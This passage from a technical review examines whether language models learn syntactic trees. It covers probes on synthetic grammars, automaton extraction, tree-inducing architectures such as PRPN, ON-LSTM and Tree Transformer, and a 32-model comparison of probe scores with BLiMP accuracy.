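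| | Level 6 (smallest phrases) | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 3 | Level 2 (largest phrases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 | 97.6 | 94.3 | 88.4 | 85.9 |
| GPT-2 with fixed attention | 100 | 98.2 | 95.8 | 93.2 | 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 100 | 99.6 | 96.3 | 84.0 | 77.5 |
| GPT-2 with random weights | 71.3 | 49.9 | 44.6 | 59.1 | 68.6 |

DeBERTa is a later variant of BERT that also learns by filling in blanks. It scored lower on the largest phrases, but the probe is able to find them, since it did so in GPT-2. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that DeBERTa doesn't need the large phrases. A model can often fill in a missing digit by matching patterns in the 20 or so digits around it, without parsing the whole string. Alternatively, DeBERTa might store the large phrases in a form that a linear probe can't read.

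The fixed-attention results are a reason for caution about methods that build trees from attention weights. In this variant, each position averages over earlier positions in windows of set lengths, regardless of the digits. A method like Mareček and Rosa's would therefore return the same tree for every string of the same length, even though the hidden states contain nearly the whole parse. The variant's predictions on this grammar were also closer to the true probabilities than those of the standard GPT-2.

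With ordinary attention, the weights did reflect the grammar. Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average attention at each distance and found that the remaining attention was strongest between the ends of neighbouring phrases. A parser such as CKY needs this connection to join two phrases into a larger one, so Allen-Zhu and Li take the pattern as evidence that the models do something similar. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) mathematically constructs a Transformer that parses this way, layer by layer. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) gives another construction for Transformers that reuse their layers in a loop, but warns that a model may be able to express a function that it can't easily learn.

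This is a good positive control for trained probes, but it doesn't test tree induction, because the probe learned from the correct symbols. Running Kim and colleagues' cutting procedure on the same models would be straightforward, and would show how much of the tree it can recover when the parse is this clear. The grammars are also more regular than English, with every digit at the same depth, which is partly why Allen-Zhu and Li chose them.

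### An English-like grammar

*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) uses a grammar with about 1,600 categories, learned from the Penn Treebank. The grammar generates sentences with roughly English structure, but its word choices don't depend on meaning. A probe therefore can't do well by using associations between words, such as that cats chase mice. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used nonsense sentences because of the same worry.

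They trained RoBERTa-style models on this text to fill in blanks. A linear probe on the 12-layer model produced constituency trees with an F1 of 71.3, about 10 points below the 81.6 scored by a parser that had the true grammar. The parser's score is a practical ceiling because the grammar allows several trees for many sentences, and someone who knows all the rules still can't always tell which tree the program used. Trees from the word vectors before the first layer scored below 41.

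Zhao and colleagues trained the probe on generated sentences and tested it on real ones from the Penn Treebank, where it still scored 64.3. Neither the model nor the probe had learned from text in which word meanings mattered, so this score measures syntax more cleanly than most probe results on real sentences do.

They also looked for the intermediate results of a specific parser, the Inside-Outside algorithm. For each category *A* and each stretch of words from *i* to *j*, it computes an inside probability, the chance that *A* produces exactly those words:

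α(*A*, *i*, *j*) = Σ_(*B*,*C*) Σₖ Pr(*A* → *B C*) α(*B*, *i*, *k*) α(*C*, *k*+1, *j*)

For *the old cat* as a noun phrase, the formula adds up the probabilities of every way to split the phrase in two. The outside probability β is the probability of generating the rest of the sentence around the phrase, here "[noun phrase] chased mice". Multiplying α by β gives the probability that the grammar generates the sentence with *A* spanning those words.

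Zhao and colleagues proved that the inside-outside algorithm gives the best possible predictions for blanks in text generated by a probabilistic grammar. A small neural probe predicted the algorithm's phrase probabilities from the model's hidden states, with a correlation of 0.93 for two-word stretches and 0.77 for ten-word ones. A linear probe's correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.51 over the same lengths, so the information about longer phrases is less directly available.

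The algorithm as constructed would need 1,600 attention heads in every layer, so the model can't be running it in that form. A version with 15 heads could still parse reasonably well, though its F1 on the Penn Treebank was about 7 points lower.

### Predicting well without parsing

A one-layer model predicted the missing words almost as well as the 12-layer model. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, was 110.6, compared with 106.7. But its trees scored 63.2, eight points lower than the 12-layer model's. Good predictions on this grammar therefore don't guarantee equally good trees.

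Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, found something similar in ordinary text. They built a predictor that merges neighbouring vectors in a tree whose shape depends only on position, not on the sentence's content. On simple children's stories, its predictions were about as good as possible for stretches of up to roughly eight tokens (words or word pieces), so correct short-range predictions are weak evidence that a model has parsed anything. Deep Transformers did better on longer stretches, although Das and colleagues caution that better training might close some of the gap.

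A model can have a nearly perfect average score and still not have learned part of the grammar. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) trained small Transformers on several hand-made grammars. They compared the models' predictions with the true probabilities, without decoding any trees. On a grammar of nested brackets, the average error was very low. It stayed low when they lengthened the text by adding bracketed groups side by side, but grew when they nested the brackets more deeply, even though the correct probabilities for the next symbol were the same in every test.

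Deeply nested strings are rare in the training text, so a model can handle them badly and still perform well on average. If an investigator uses such a model as a positive control and a method misses the deepest phrases, the investigator might wrongly blame the method. It is safer to check the model's predictions at each depth first.

Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, chose a task where parsing is hard to avoid. A network receives a string and must output the root symbol of its tree. Each symbol can expand into two or three others, so the tree's shape varies from string to string. The paper argues that a network that doesn't rebuild the tree would need an unmanageable number of examples, which has been proved for a simpler version of the task where the tree's shape is fixed.

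They also worked out how a learner could rebuild it. Pairs of neighbouring symbols that come from the same parent have the same statistical relationship to the root. A learner can group such pairs, replace each with a symbol for its parent, and repeat the process one level up. Triples work much the same way once the learner subtracts the effect of the pairs inside them. In the limit of a large set of symbols, this procedure provably recovers the rules.

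The theory predicts that with *v* symbols per level and few rules per symbol, the number of examples the procedure needs grows as *v*², so doubling the symbols takes four times the data. With many more rules and three levels, it grows as *v*⁵, so doubling the symbols takes 32 times the data. Convolutional networks, which are best known for processing images, followed both predictions. Parley and colleagues tested only the *v*² prediction on Transformers, which also followed it.

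This evidence is indirect because it matches the amount of data the networks need to the amount a parsing procedure needs, without locating a tree inside the networks. The networks are still good candidates for a positive control, since there is a reason besides the probe to think the tree is present.

### Teaching a model a tree

Another kind of control changes what a single model has learned. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) taught partly trained language models a category tree for eight invented creatures or objects. The design would carry over to syntax trees.

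The tree has three levels of two-way splits, like a family tree of animals dividing into mammals and birds. Every node has two made-up properties, which everything below it shares. Each training sentence gives one property of one item, as in "bisder gruffles deakly", and never mentions a category. For 5,000 training steps, the researchers mixed these sentences into the model's normal training text, where they made up about 2–4% of the tokens.

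They took the hidden state for each item's name and clustered the items without any labels. The procedure pairs all eight items so that the total distance within pairs is as small as possible, then pairs the pairs, and finally joins the two halves. Before the teaching, the resulting tree didn't match the true one. Afterwards, it matched perfectly in the billion-parameter OLMo 2 and almost perfectly in the much smaller Pythia 160M.

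The before-and-after comparison used the same architecture, layer and clustering procedure, so none of these alone can have produced the match. Each run also used new invented words, so the names are unlikely to have revealed the categories.

Sobotka and colleagues' clustering always returns a balanced tree with two-way splits, which is the true shape, so it had to recover only the arrangement of the items. There are 315 possible arrangements, so a perfect match by luck is unlikely, but not extremely unlikely. The published trees come from a single run, but average similarities from three runs support them, since items were more alike the deeper the category they shared.

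The tree also affected behaviour. After learning a new property of one item, the models extended it more readily to the item's closest relative than to others. This preference disappeared when the training sentences gave items no properties in common, and it faded within a few hundred steps once the lessons stopped. In another experiment, the researchers regrouped the same items into a different tree, and the models' preferences gradually shifted to match. Clustering the hidden states again then would be an even stricter test, because a sound method should return the new tree for the same eight names.

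For syntax, an investigator could train a model further on sentences from an invented grammar and extract trees before and after. Some improvement in the trees might come just from the model learning which words tend to be neighbours. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, use a design that could control for this. They trained identical Transformers on two kinds of artificial text with similar surface statistics, only one of which had a hierarchy behind it. They were studying how models reuse patterns from earlier in a text, but the same design could test a tree-extraction method, which should do well on the hierarchical version and poorly on the flat one.

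### Programming languages

Code provides exact reference trees without the need for artificial text. A programming language's parser assigns one syntax tree to each valid program, which avoids disagreement between annotators.

Wan and colleagues (2022), in *What Do They Capture?*, applied untrained tree induction to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two Transformers trained on source code. They used much the same cutting procedure as Kim and colleagues and concluded that the models could induce syntax trees. Hernández López and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, trained a probe like Hewitt and Manning's to recover whole syntax trees. The probe worked on five models, best in the middle layers, and needed only a small part of the hidden-state space.

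Success on code is limited evidence that a method can recover a grammar, because programs mark much of their structure explicitly. In `f(a, g(b))`, the brackets show where the phrases begin and end. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided code-like grammars for this reason, noting that a program can parse Python as it reads, without revising earlier decisions. A method that succeeds on code might only be following brackets and indentation, though failure would still indicate a serious problem.

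Arithmetic without brackets is a better test. `a + b * c` groups as `a + (b * c)`, and `a * b + c` groups as `(a * b) + c`. Swapping the operators reverses the direction of branching but leaves every variable in place, so a method that always branches in one direction will get exactly one of the two right.

Schulz and colleagues used an artificial grammar resembling Python and found that its known structure had some effect on models' internals. They trained one group of two-layer models on the whole grammar, and another group on one of its components before the whole grammar. Attention layers were more similar across models in the second group, averaging 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 in the first. This measure compares models with each other and not with a syntax tree, so it provides little evidence about whether a method could extract the tree.

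### From trees to rules

A grammar covers sentences that nobody has written yet, as well as those in a test set. Correct trees for the test set don't determine the grammar, because different rules can produce the same trees. For example, the rule "cut before the first verb" produces the same trees as the true grammar on simple sentences.

Li and colleagues tried to derive grammar rules from the trees that their head-ranking method had extracted from six models. They fitted a probabilistic grammar to the trees, adjusting it to make the sentences and their trees as probable as possible. The fitted grammar has numbered categories instead of named ones such as "noun phrase" and "verb phrase", so they matched each number to the treebank category it overlapped with most. They then checked how many of the rules used were correct.

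The procedure got between 22% and 27% of the rules right with the models' trees. It reached only 46% with the treebank's own trees, so the ceiling is again far below 100%. On parts of speech, the grammars scored 62–68% with the models' trees and 66% with the treebank's, so that result evidently depends more on the words than on the trees. Fitting a grammar to right-branching trees would be a useful addition, because it would show how many rules the procedure gets right when the trees contain no information about the sentence.

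A fitted grammar summarises the extracted trees, but nothing in the procedure ensures that the language model follows the grammar's rules on new sentences. Research on recurrent networks has tested extracted rules more directly. These rules usually take the form of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that changes state as it reads each symbol and accepts or rejects the string at the end.

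The standard algorithm for learning automata is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It sends a "teacher" two kinds of query. A membership query tests whether a string belongs to the language. An equivalence query tests whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher must return a string that the automaton misclassifies. Suppose a network accepts balanced brackets nested up to two deep, and the first proposed automaton handles only one level. The string (()) is a counterexample, and the algorithm adds a state to handle it. If every answer is right, L* always finds the smallest automaton for the language, and the number of queries grows only moderately with the automaton's size.

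Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used a trained network as the teacher. Membership queries are easy, since the network can classify the string. Equivalence queries are hard because there are infinitely many strings to check. To handle them, they divided the network's possible hidden states into regions and treated each region as a state in a second, rough automaton. Where this automaton and the proposed one disagreed about a string, they ran the network on it. If the network contradicted the proposed automaton, the string was a counterexample. Otherwise, the regions were too coarse and they divided them further.

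The method found simple strings that networks misclassified despite perfect accuracy on their test sets. Every counterexample it finds is real. Agreement between the rough automaton and the proposal is less conclusive, because both may have missed the same strings.

Random testing gives a guarantee that is easier to state. If an automaton and a network disagreed on at least 1% of strings, the chance that they would agree on all of 300 random strings would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But this applies only to strings drawn the same way as the test strings. If the test strings rarely include deep nesting, which is where Schulz and colleagues found their models' errors, the automaton could disagree with the network on every deeply nested string and still pass.

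Nesting also makes automata large. An automaton for one type of bracket nested up to ten deep needs 12 states, including one for rejected strings. With two types, it needs 2,048 because it must also track the order of the open brackets. No finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting. To get a grammar that can, Yellin and Weiss (2021), in *Synthesizing Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted a series of growing automata from a network and looked for the pattern by which each one extended the last. They could turn the pattern into a context-free grammar, though only for a restricted class of languages, mostly variations on nested brackets.

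These methods would be hard to apply to a large language model. L* has to determine the effect of every symbol in every state, and large language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens. These models also give probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting sentences, so the investigator has to decide how improbable a sentence must be to count as ungrammatical. A Transformer also lacks the kind of hidden state that Weiss and colleagues divided into regions, a single state of fixed size that summarizes all the input so far.

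## When developers build tree structure into a model, does the model learn and use it?

Finding a grammar inside an ordinary network is hard, partly because nobody knows where to look. Some developers have therefore built networks in which one component produces a tree and the rest of the network follows its structure. They train most of these networks on raw text or some other task, without labelled trees, and claim that sensible trees emerge. Other researchers have since checked several of these claims.

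### PRPN

*Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* (Shen, Lin and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Parsing-Reading-Predict Network (PRPN), a next-word prediction model whose tree component limits how far back it can look. A small network assigns a syntactic distance to each gap between neighbouring words, using only the last few words. When the model reads a word, it can look back past an earlier word only if the distance before the new word is larger than the distance before the earlier one.

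Suppose the gaps in *the old cat chased mice* are 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. The gap before *chased* is the largest, so at that point the model can use the whole of *the old cat*. At *mice* the gap is only 0.3, and the model can't see past *chased*. The rule is gradual so that training can adjust it. The memory of word *i* at word *t* is multiplied by

αᵢ₊₁ × … × αₜ₋₁, where αⱼ = ½ [1 + clip(10 (*d*ₜ − *d*ⱼ))]

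Here *d*ⱼ is the gap before word *j*, and "clip" limits a number to between −1 and 1. For *mice*, the factor for *chased* is 0, which sets everything before *chased* to 0.

PRPN's developers reported an F1 of 70.0 on Penn Treebank sentences of up to ten words, compared with 61.7 for right-branching trees. They also reported that perplexity rose from 62.0 to 64.4 when they replaced the tree component with ordinary attention.

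Htut, Cho and Bowman (2018), in *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models*, tried to reproduce the parsing result and found serious problems with the experiment. The developers had used one configuration for predicting words and another for parsing. They had also trained and tuned the parsing version on what was effectively the test set, though the training used only the text, not the trees.

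The main result held up, although the flaws had given reason to doubt it. In the original set-up, five runs averaged 64.7 with a best of 70.9, so the published 70.0 was closer to a best run than a typical one. But the configuration meant for predicting words averaged 70.5 when Htut and colleagues trained it only on the training section and used prediction error to decide when to stop. Training on the test sentences and stopping by parsing score had made little difference.

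The same configuration averaged 37.4 on full-length sentences, but whether that is good depends on the baseline. Htut and colleagues list 16.5 for right-branching trees, while a later paper on the same test set lists 39.8. The difference probably comes from punctuation, which can reduce a right-branching tree's score to nearly zero. Compared with the higher figure, PRPN's trees are no better overall than trees built by a fixed rule. They still included 64% of noun phrases in the best run, compared with 22% for random trees, so the model had learned something about phrases.

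### Ordered Neurons

The later paper, *Ordered Neurons* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2018), introduces ON-LSTM, a modified LSTM. An ordinary LSTM keeps a running memory made of many numbers, and at each word it computes separately how much of each number to erase. ON-LSTM ranks the numbers and links their erasure, so that erasing a high-ranking number also erases all the lower ones. High-ranking numbers should then hold information about long phrases, and low-ranking ones about short phrases. When a long phrase ends, the model should erase much of its memory.

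The ordering comes from a running total. With four numbers, the network might produce the shares 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, whose running total is 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The network keeps roughly these proportions of the four numbers, from the lowest-ranking to the highest. The proportions sum to 2.8, so the amount erased is 4 − 2.8 = 1.2. This is the word's score, and the parser cuts the sentence before the word with the highest score.

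Trees from the model's second layer averaged 47.7 on full-length sentences, about 8 points more than right-branching trees. Trees from the first and third layers scored 20.0 and 36.6, so a user without labelled trees wouldn't know which layer to trust.

The behavioural evidence was mixed. Shen and colleagues tested whether ON-LSTM gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, a test on which guessing scores 50%. ON-LSTM beat an ordinary LSTM by 3 to 6 percentage points when a relative clause separated the subject from its verb, but did slightly worse on all five tests of agreement over short distances.

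Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, asked whether ON-LSTM's special design was necessary. They trained an ordinary LSTM, added up how much it erased at each word, and gave those totals to the same parser. The resulting trees scored 47.0 on full-length sentences, close to ON-LSTM's 47.7. The gap was larger on short sentences, where the ordinary LSTM scored 60.1 against ON-LSTM's 65.1.

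They also analysed the parser that PRPN and ON-LSTM share. Like the one used with perturbed masking, it splits off the first word after every cut, so it can't produce some trees. It can produce 13 of the 14 binary trees over five words, but only 2,327 of the 4,862 over ten.

The parser also leans to the right. If all orderings of the scores are equally likely, a group of words at the end of the sentence is twice as likely to become a phrase as an equally long group at the start. This lean helps surprisingly little when the network has learned nothing. With random scores, the parser gets 19.9 on full-length sentences, compared with 18.3 for random trees and 16.8 for a mirror-image parser that leans left.

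The trained LSTM's score fell far more, from 47.0 to 33.8, with the mirror-image parser. Dyer and colleagues see this as a warning that the parser inflates scores in right-branching languages like English. Some of the fall may also occur because an LSTM should erase most when it reads the first word of a new phrase, and the mirror-image parser puts that word into the previous phrase.

The ordinary LSTM's trees scored 27 points above random input to the same parser, so it had learned something relevant. But good trees don't show the value of the architecture, since a network without ordered neurons scored nearly as well.

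### Trees learned for a task

In *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?* (2017), Williams, Drozdov and Bowman studied two networks that learned to parse while learning to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Both build a sentence's vector by merging neighbouring words and phrases, so they have to use their trees. ST-Gumbel repeatedly scores every neighbouring pair and merges the highest-scoring one. RL-SPINN reads from left to right and chooses at each step whether to take in a word or merge. Its training rewards choices that lead to correct answers.

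If such a network had found a better grammar than the linguists', separate training runs should find roughly the same grammar. Williams and colleagues trained each network five times and compared the trees from the different runs. The table also gives the average F1 on the Penn Treebank and the best run's accuracy on the MNLI inference task. For random and balanced trees, the accuracy comes from a similar network that was given those trees.

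| | F1 between runs | F1 on the treebank | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-Gumbel | 49.9 | 19.0 | 69.5% |
| RL-SPINN | 92.7 | 13.2 | 67.3% |
| Network trained on a parser's trees | 73.2 | 54.3 | 68.1% |
| Random trees | 32.6 | 21.3 | 68.0% |
| Balanced trees | 100 | 21.3 | 68.2% |

RL-SPINN's runs agreed closely because nearly all its trees were left-branching. Such trees merge each new word with everything before it, which reduces the network to a sequential model, and the network can learn to build them without using the words. High agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence of learned structure until the investigator has compared the trees with fixed ones, such as purely left-branching trees.

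ST-Gumbel's trees were less trivial but no closer to a recognised grammar. The network grouped the first two words of a sentence 77% of the time, which produced phrases such as "Kings frequently". It tended to pair negation words with the next word, which is sometimes reasonable. Its trees were also shallow. Williams and colleagues suggest that this helps because each word passes through fewer merging steps.

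Neither network found English grammar, partly because the right trees hardly improved the answers, so training did little to favor them. In the accuracy column, the network given ready-made trees scored 68.2% with a conventional parser's trees, the same as with balanced trees, and 68.0% with random ones. An LSTM with no trees scored 69.1%.

### Tree Transformer

Wang, Lee and Chen (2019), in *Tree Transformer*, added a tree component to a BERT-style model. In each layer, a "constituent attention" module gives every pair of neighbouring words a link strength *a* between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the attention between two words by the product of all the links between them:

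*C*(*i*, *j*) = *a*ᵢ × *a*ᵢ₊₁ × … × *a*ⱼ₋₁

If the links in *the old cat chased mice* are 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, attention between *the* and *cat* keeps 81% of its strength, while attention between *the* and *mice* keeps 7%. Links can only get stronger from one layer to the next, so small groups merge into larger ones until every word can attend to every other. Cutting the sentence at its weakest links gives a tree.

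Each word has to divide its linking between its left and right neighbours. Wang and colleagues found that without this restriction, the model linked all the words together and became an ordinary Transformer. Training to fill in blanks evidently does not favour phrase boundaries by itself.

With ten layers, Tree Transformer reached a median F1 of 49.5 on full-length sentences, about 10 points above right-branching trees. The median was 50.5 when the training text included the test sentences. Tree Transformer also predicted masked words better than an ordinary Transformer with the same number of layers (perplexity 45.7 versus 48.5). Starting from a trained BERT lowered the prediction error but gave much worse trees. Wang and colleagues explain that a well-trained Transformer can keep improving its predictions without producing sensible trees.

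Ginn (2024), in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, trained a Tree Transformer the size of BERT-base on about 51 million tokens, roughly 50 times as much text as the original. Within each layer, the links were almost identical, close to 0.5 in the first layer, 0.75 in the second and 0.875 in the third. These values result when every word divides its linking evenly, since each layer then closes half the remaining distance to 1. From the fourth layer up, the model was essentially an ordinary Transformer.

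Small differences between the links still determined a tree for every sentence. In simple sentences, the model grouped a determiner with its noun 93% of the time. But when an adjective stood between them, it grouped the determiner with the adjective first in 82% of sentences. It treated relative clauses as a unit only 5% of the time. Ginn suspects that the model tends to merge the first two words of a sentence, which would explain both the 93% and the 82%.

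The component also did little to improve the model's behaviour. The models were trained to detect errors in subject-verb agreement, then tested on sentences where relying on the nearest noun gives the wrong answer. The pre-trained Tree Transformer had an F1 of 66.7, the pre-trained BERT 65.5, and a BERT without pre-training 67.4. On sentences with about eight levels of embedded clauses, the pre-trained Tree Transformer scored 57.4 and the pre-trained BERT 54.6.

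This doesn't mean the original trees were an error. Ginn trained the larger model on blocks of 512 tokens and never scored it on the Penn Treebank, and the original used a much smaller corpus. The formulas also differ. In Wang and colleagues' version, the link between two words combines how strongly each links to the other, so the link between a close pair can approach 1 in a single layer. Ginn's paper combines one word's leftward and rightward shares, which add up to 1, so a layer can contribute at most 0.5, when the split is even. If the code follows the printed formula, this change may have helped flatten the links.

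### Swapping the real tree for a wrong one

None of these studies of language models tested whether the particular tree matters for predicting words. *Transformer Grammars* (Sartran, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a model that gets its trees from a parser. The model generates a sentence together with its brackets. When it closes the bracket after *the old cat*, it combines the parts into a single vector. Later words can attend to that vector but not to *the*, *old* or *cat*, so any information they use about the phrase has to come from the vector.

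Sartran and colleagues trained the model on real trees, then trained it again on left-branching, right-branching and reversed ones. A reversed tree keeps the words in order but reverses the bracketing. For comparison, they trained a Transformer given the same brackets but with no restrictions on attention, and another given only words. The syntactic score comes from 31 sets of tests in which a model has to assign higher probability to some continuations than to others. Perplexity is measured on single sentences of news text.

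| Trees used | Syntactic score, Transformer Grammar | Syntactic score, unrestricted Transformer | Perplexity, Transformer Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real trees | 82.5 | 80.2 | 31.5 |
| Left-branching | 57.2 | 64.3 | 45.4 |
| Right-branching | 52.1 | 53.4 | 34.2 |
| Reversed | 53.9 | 57.3 | 49.3 |
| None (words only) | – | 69.5 | 32.2 |

Real trees raise the syntactic score by 13 points over words alone, and wrong trees lower it by 12 to 17. The benefit therefore comes from the correct structure rather than from the mere presence of brackets. The unrestricted Transformer shows the same pattern, although nothing forces it to follow the brackets. The wrong trees may exaggerate the harm because they keep labels such as "noun phrase" but attach them to the wrong words, which makes them misleading as well as uninformative.

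Restricting attention made the model's predictions worse on whole documents, where the Transformer Grammar's perplexity was 26.3, compared with 23.1 for words alone and 22.1 for the unrestricted Transformer with trees. Sartran and colleagues found that it was worse at predicting rare words and at repeating words from earlier sentences, whose exact wording it can no longer attend to.

TreeReg, introduced in Nandi, Manning and Murty's *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization* (2025), leaves the architecture unchanged and adds a training penalty when hidden states don't fit the phrases in a sentence's tree. As with Transformer Grammars, the trees come from a parser. Models trained this way scored up to 9.5 points higher on syntactic tests, and their perplexity was up to 10% lower on text unlike their training data. These gains show that correct trees are useful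 to a language model, but not that a model would learn them from raw text.

### Three newer designs compared

*Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (2025) returns to models that have to find their own trees. It trained three designs on about 100 million tokens of English, with three runs of each:

- **StructFormer** predicts a distance for each gap and a height for each word. It turns them into the probability that one word depends on another, and these probabilities limit attention.
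- **UDGN** does something similar, but a recurrent network that reads in both directions predicts the dependencies.
- **GPST** builds a binary constituency tree from the bottom up and learns to generate the sentence along with the steps that build the tree.

Different runs of the same design produced different English trees. One GPST run had an F1 of 16.4 with left-branching trees and another had 39.8, so even the overall branching direction varied. When the study took the most likely head for each word in StructFormer and UDGN, fewer than 7% of the results were connected trees. StructFormer attached 80–86% of words to an immediate neighbour, and only 14–26% to the head that a conventional parser chose. Its developers had obtained a much better score by turning the model's distances into a constituency tree. The study examined the dependencies instead because they control the model's attention.

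The designs did not improve performance on BLiMP, a collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. An ordinary Transformer chose the grammatical sentence 76.3% of the time, compared with 73.5% for StructFormer, 72.4% for GPST and 69.8% for UDGN. GPST was best at subject-verb agreement, scoring 87.6% compared with the ordinary Transformer's 85.6%, but it was far behind on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out repeated words.

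The study also trained the models on strings of nested brackets, where the correct structure is certain. With 64 types of bracket, UDGN recovered 72–84% of the links between matching brackets, and GPST found about 88% of the reference phrases. StructFormer recovered 7.6% of the links in each of its three runs. Yet all three models could tell correct strings from faulty ones almost perfectly at the lengths seen in training. StructFormer's tree component gave many possible links almost the same probability, so the model was matching brackets with some other part of its network.

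The designs' results diverged on longer strings. In a simpler bracket language that imitates agreement, GPST was the most accurate and lost the least accuracy when the faulty brackets were far apart. StructFormer was the weakest of the three and only slightly better than an ordinary Transformer. GPST, the design with good trees, also generalised best here, which at least suggests that it makes some use of its trees.

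### When the component is evidence

Whether a model learns and uses its built-in tree structure depends largely on whether it can bypass that structure. Tree Transformer's upper layers let every word attend to every other, and StructFormer has ordinary layers before its tree component. Training can therefore improve either model's predictions while the tree component converges on nearly equal values. The parser will still turn those values into a tree, but the tree describes a component that has little effect on the model's predictions.

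Closing off routes around the tree ensures that the model uses it, but not that the tree is grammatical. RL-SPINN could not bypass its trees, and the trees it produced were left-branching. To count as evidence of learned syntax, trees have to come from the training text, beat the trees that the same parser produces from random scores, and keep their main features from run to run. If the claim is that the design made the difference, the trees that the same parser extracts from an ordinary network should also be worse.

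Even then, the model might benefit from some limit on attention rather than from those particular phrases. PRPN's perplexity rose without its tree component, but this doesn't settle the question because ordinary attention replaced the component, not a different tree. A more informative experiment would retrain PRPN or GPST with its trees fixed to random, right-branching or parser-made ones. Williams and colleagues found that such a swap made almost no difference when models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Language modelling is a more promising test, because Transformer Grammars did worse at it with the wrong trees than with no trees.

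## Do the recovered trees explain what the model does?

In a Transformer Grammar, limits on attention make the tree matter. An ordinary language model has no such limits, so a tree recovered from its hidden states may have nothing to do with its output. Researchers have looked for a connection in three ways, from weakest to strongest:

1. **Across models:** do models with better trees also handle grammar better?
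2. **Across sentences:** does a model succeed on the sentences where its tree is right?
3. **By intervention:** if the investigator changes the structure inside the model, does the output change as the new structure predicts?

The first two are correlations, which can have other causes.

### Comparing 32 models

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared 32 open models ranging from 14 million to 8 billion parameters. They measured grammatical behaviour with BLiMP, the collection of paired sentences also used to test StructFormer and GPST. It has 67 test suites of 1,000 pairs each, covering 13 grammatical phenomena.

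They trained three probes on each model: the structural probe, a variant that can only rotate the hidden states and rescale each coordinate, and a head-word probe. The head-word probe predicts which word each word depends on, so it also has to get the direction of each link right. The training data was Penn Treebank sentences with dependency trees from an automatic parser.

A model whose hidden states are good in general might do well on both the probes and BLiMP, whether or not syntax connects the two. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe unrelated to sentence structure. It predicts how far apart two words are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that don't depend on context. It compares only words with the same part of speech, so telling nouns from verbs doesn't help.

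They then fitted a straight line across the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score

| Probe | β₁ | *p* | Adjusted *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotate-and-rescale variant | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, structural probe's best layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, head-word probe's best layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

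Adjusted *R*² is the share of the variation between models that the fitted line explains, with a correction for chance that can push it below zero. For the structural probe, recovering 10 percentage points more edges is associated with 1.3 points more accuracy on BLiMP, but this association isn't statistically significant. The only significant result in the table comes from the control probe.

Among the 13 phenomena, only agreement between a pronoun such as *herself* and the noun it refers to showed a significant relation with a syntactic probe. But the control probe predicted accuracy on irregular word forms about as well, so Agarwal and colleagues warn against reading much into an isolated correlation. For subject-verb agreement, where a correct tree should help, the structural probe's adjusted *R*² was 0.007, and the slope was slightly negative.

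Agarwal and colleagues also compared the probe with the model on individual sentences. In one suite, the model has to prefer *The prints of every vase aggravate Nina* to the same sentence with *aggravates*. The verb has to agree with its subject, *prints*, so the critical edge connects *prints* and *aggravate*. They checked the critical edge in four difficult suites, two on agreement and two on sentences where a word such as *who* has moved away from its verb. In three of the four suites, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40–60% of pairs.

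Whole-tree scores were little better at predicting success. Only 8 of the 67 suites had five or more models with significantly better trees on the pairs they got right.

### What the null result rules out

The comparison across models is less conclusive than it looks. The reported figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 between the structural probe's score and BLiMP accuracy. With 32 models, that is below the roughly 0.35 needed for statistical significance. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.57, so the data are compatible with both no relation and a fairly strong one. The models also aren't independent, since they include four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia. Most of them do well on BLiMP, which leaves little variation for any probe to explain.

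The match rate of 40–60% also needs careful interpretation. Suppose a model chooses correctly on 90% of pairs and the probe finds the critical edge in 50%. The match rate is 60% if all the model's mistakes fall on sentences where the probe also fails, and 40% if they all fall where the probe succeeds. It must therefore lie between 40% and 60%, however the model's choices relate to the probe's results. The match rate is more informative for a model that is right about half the time, and accuracy on these suites varied widely. Reporting each model's match rate beside the lowest and highest possible values would make the result much easier to interpret.

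The probe may also measure the wrong thing. To choose between *aggravate* and *aggravates*, a model needs only information about whether the subject is plural. An attention head could carry that information from the subject to the verb even if the distances between hidden states fit the tree badly. The annotation also causes problems because Universal Dependencies attaches the subject of *have alarmed* to *alarmed*, although *have* is the word that agrees with it. Agarwal and colleagues had to drop such pairs, which left 236 and 345 of the 1,000 pairs in the two agreement suites.

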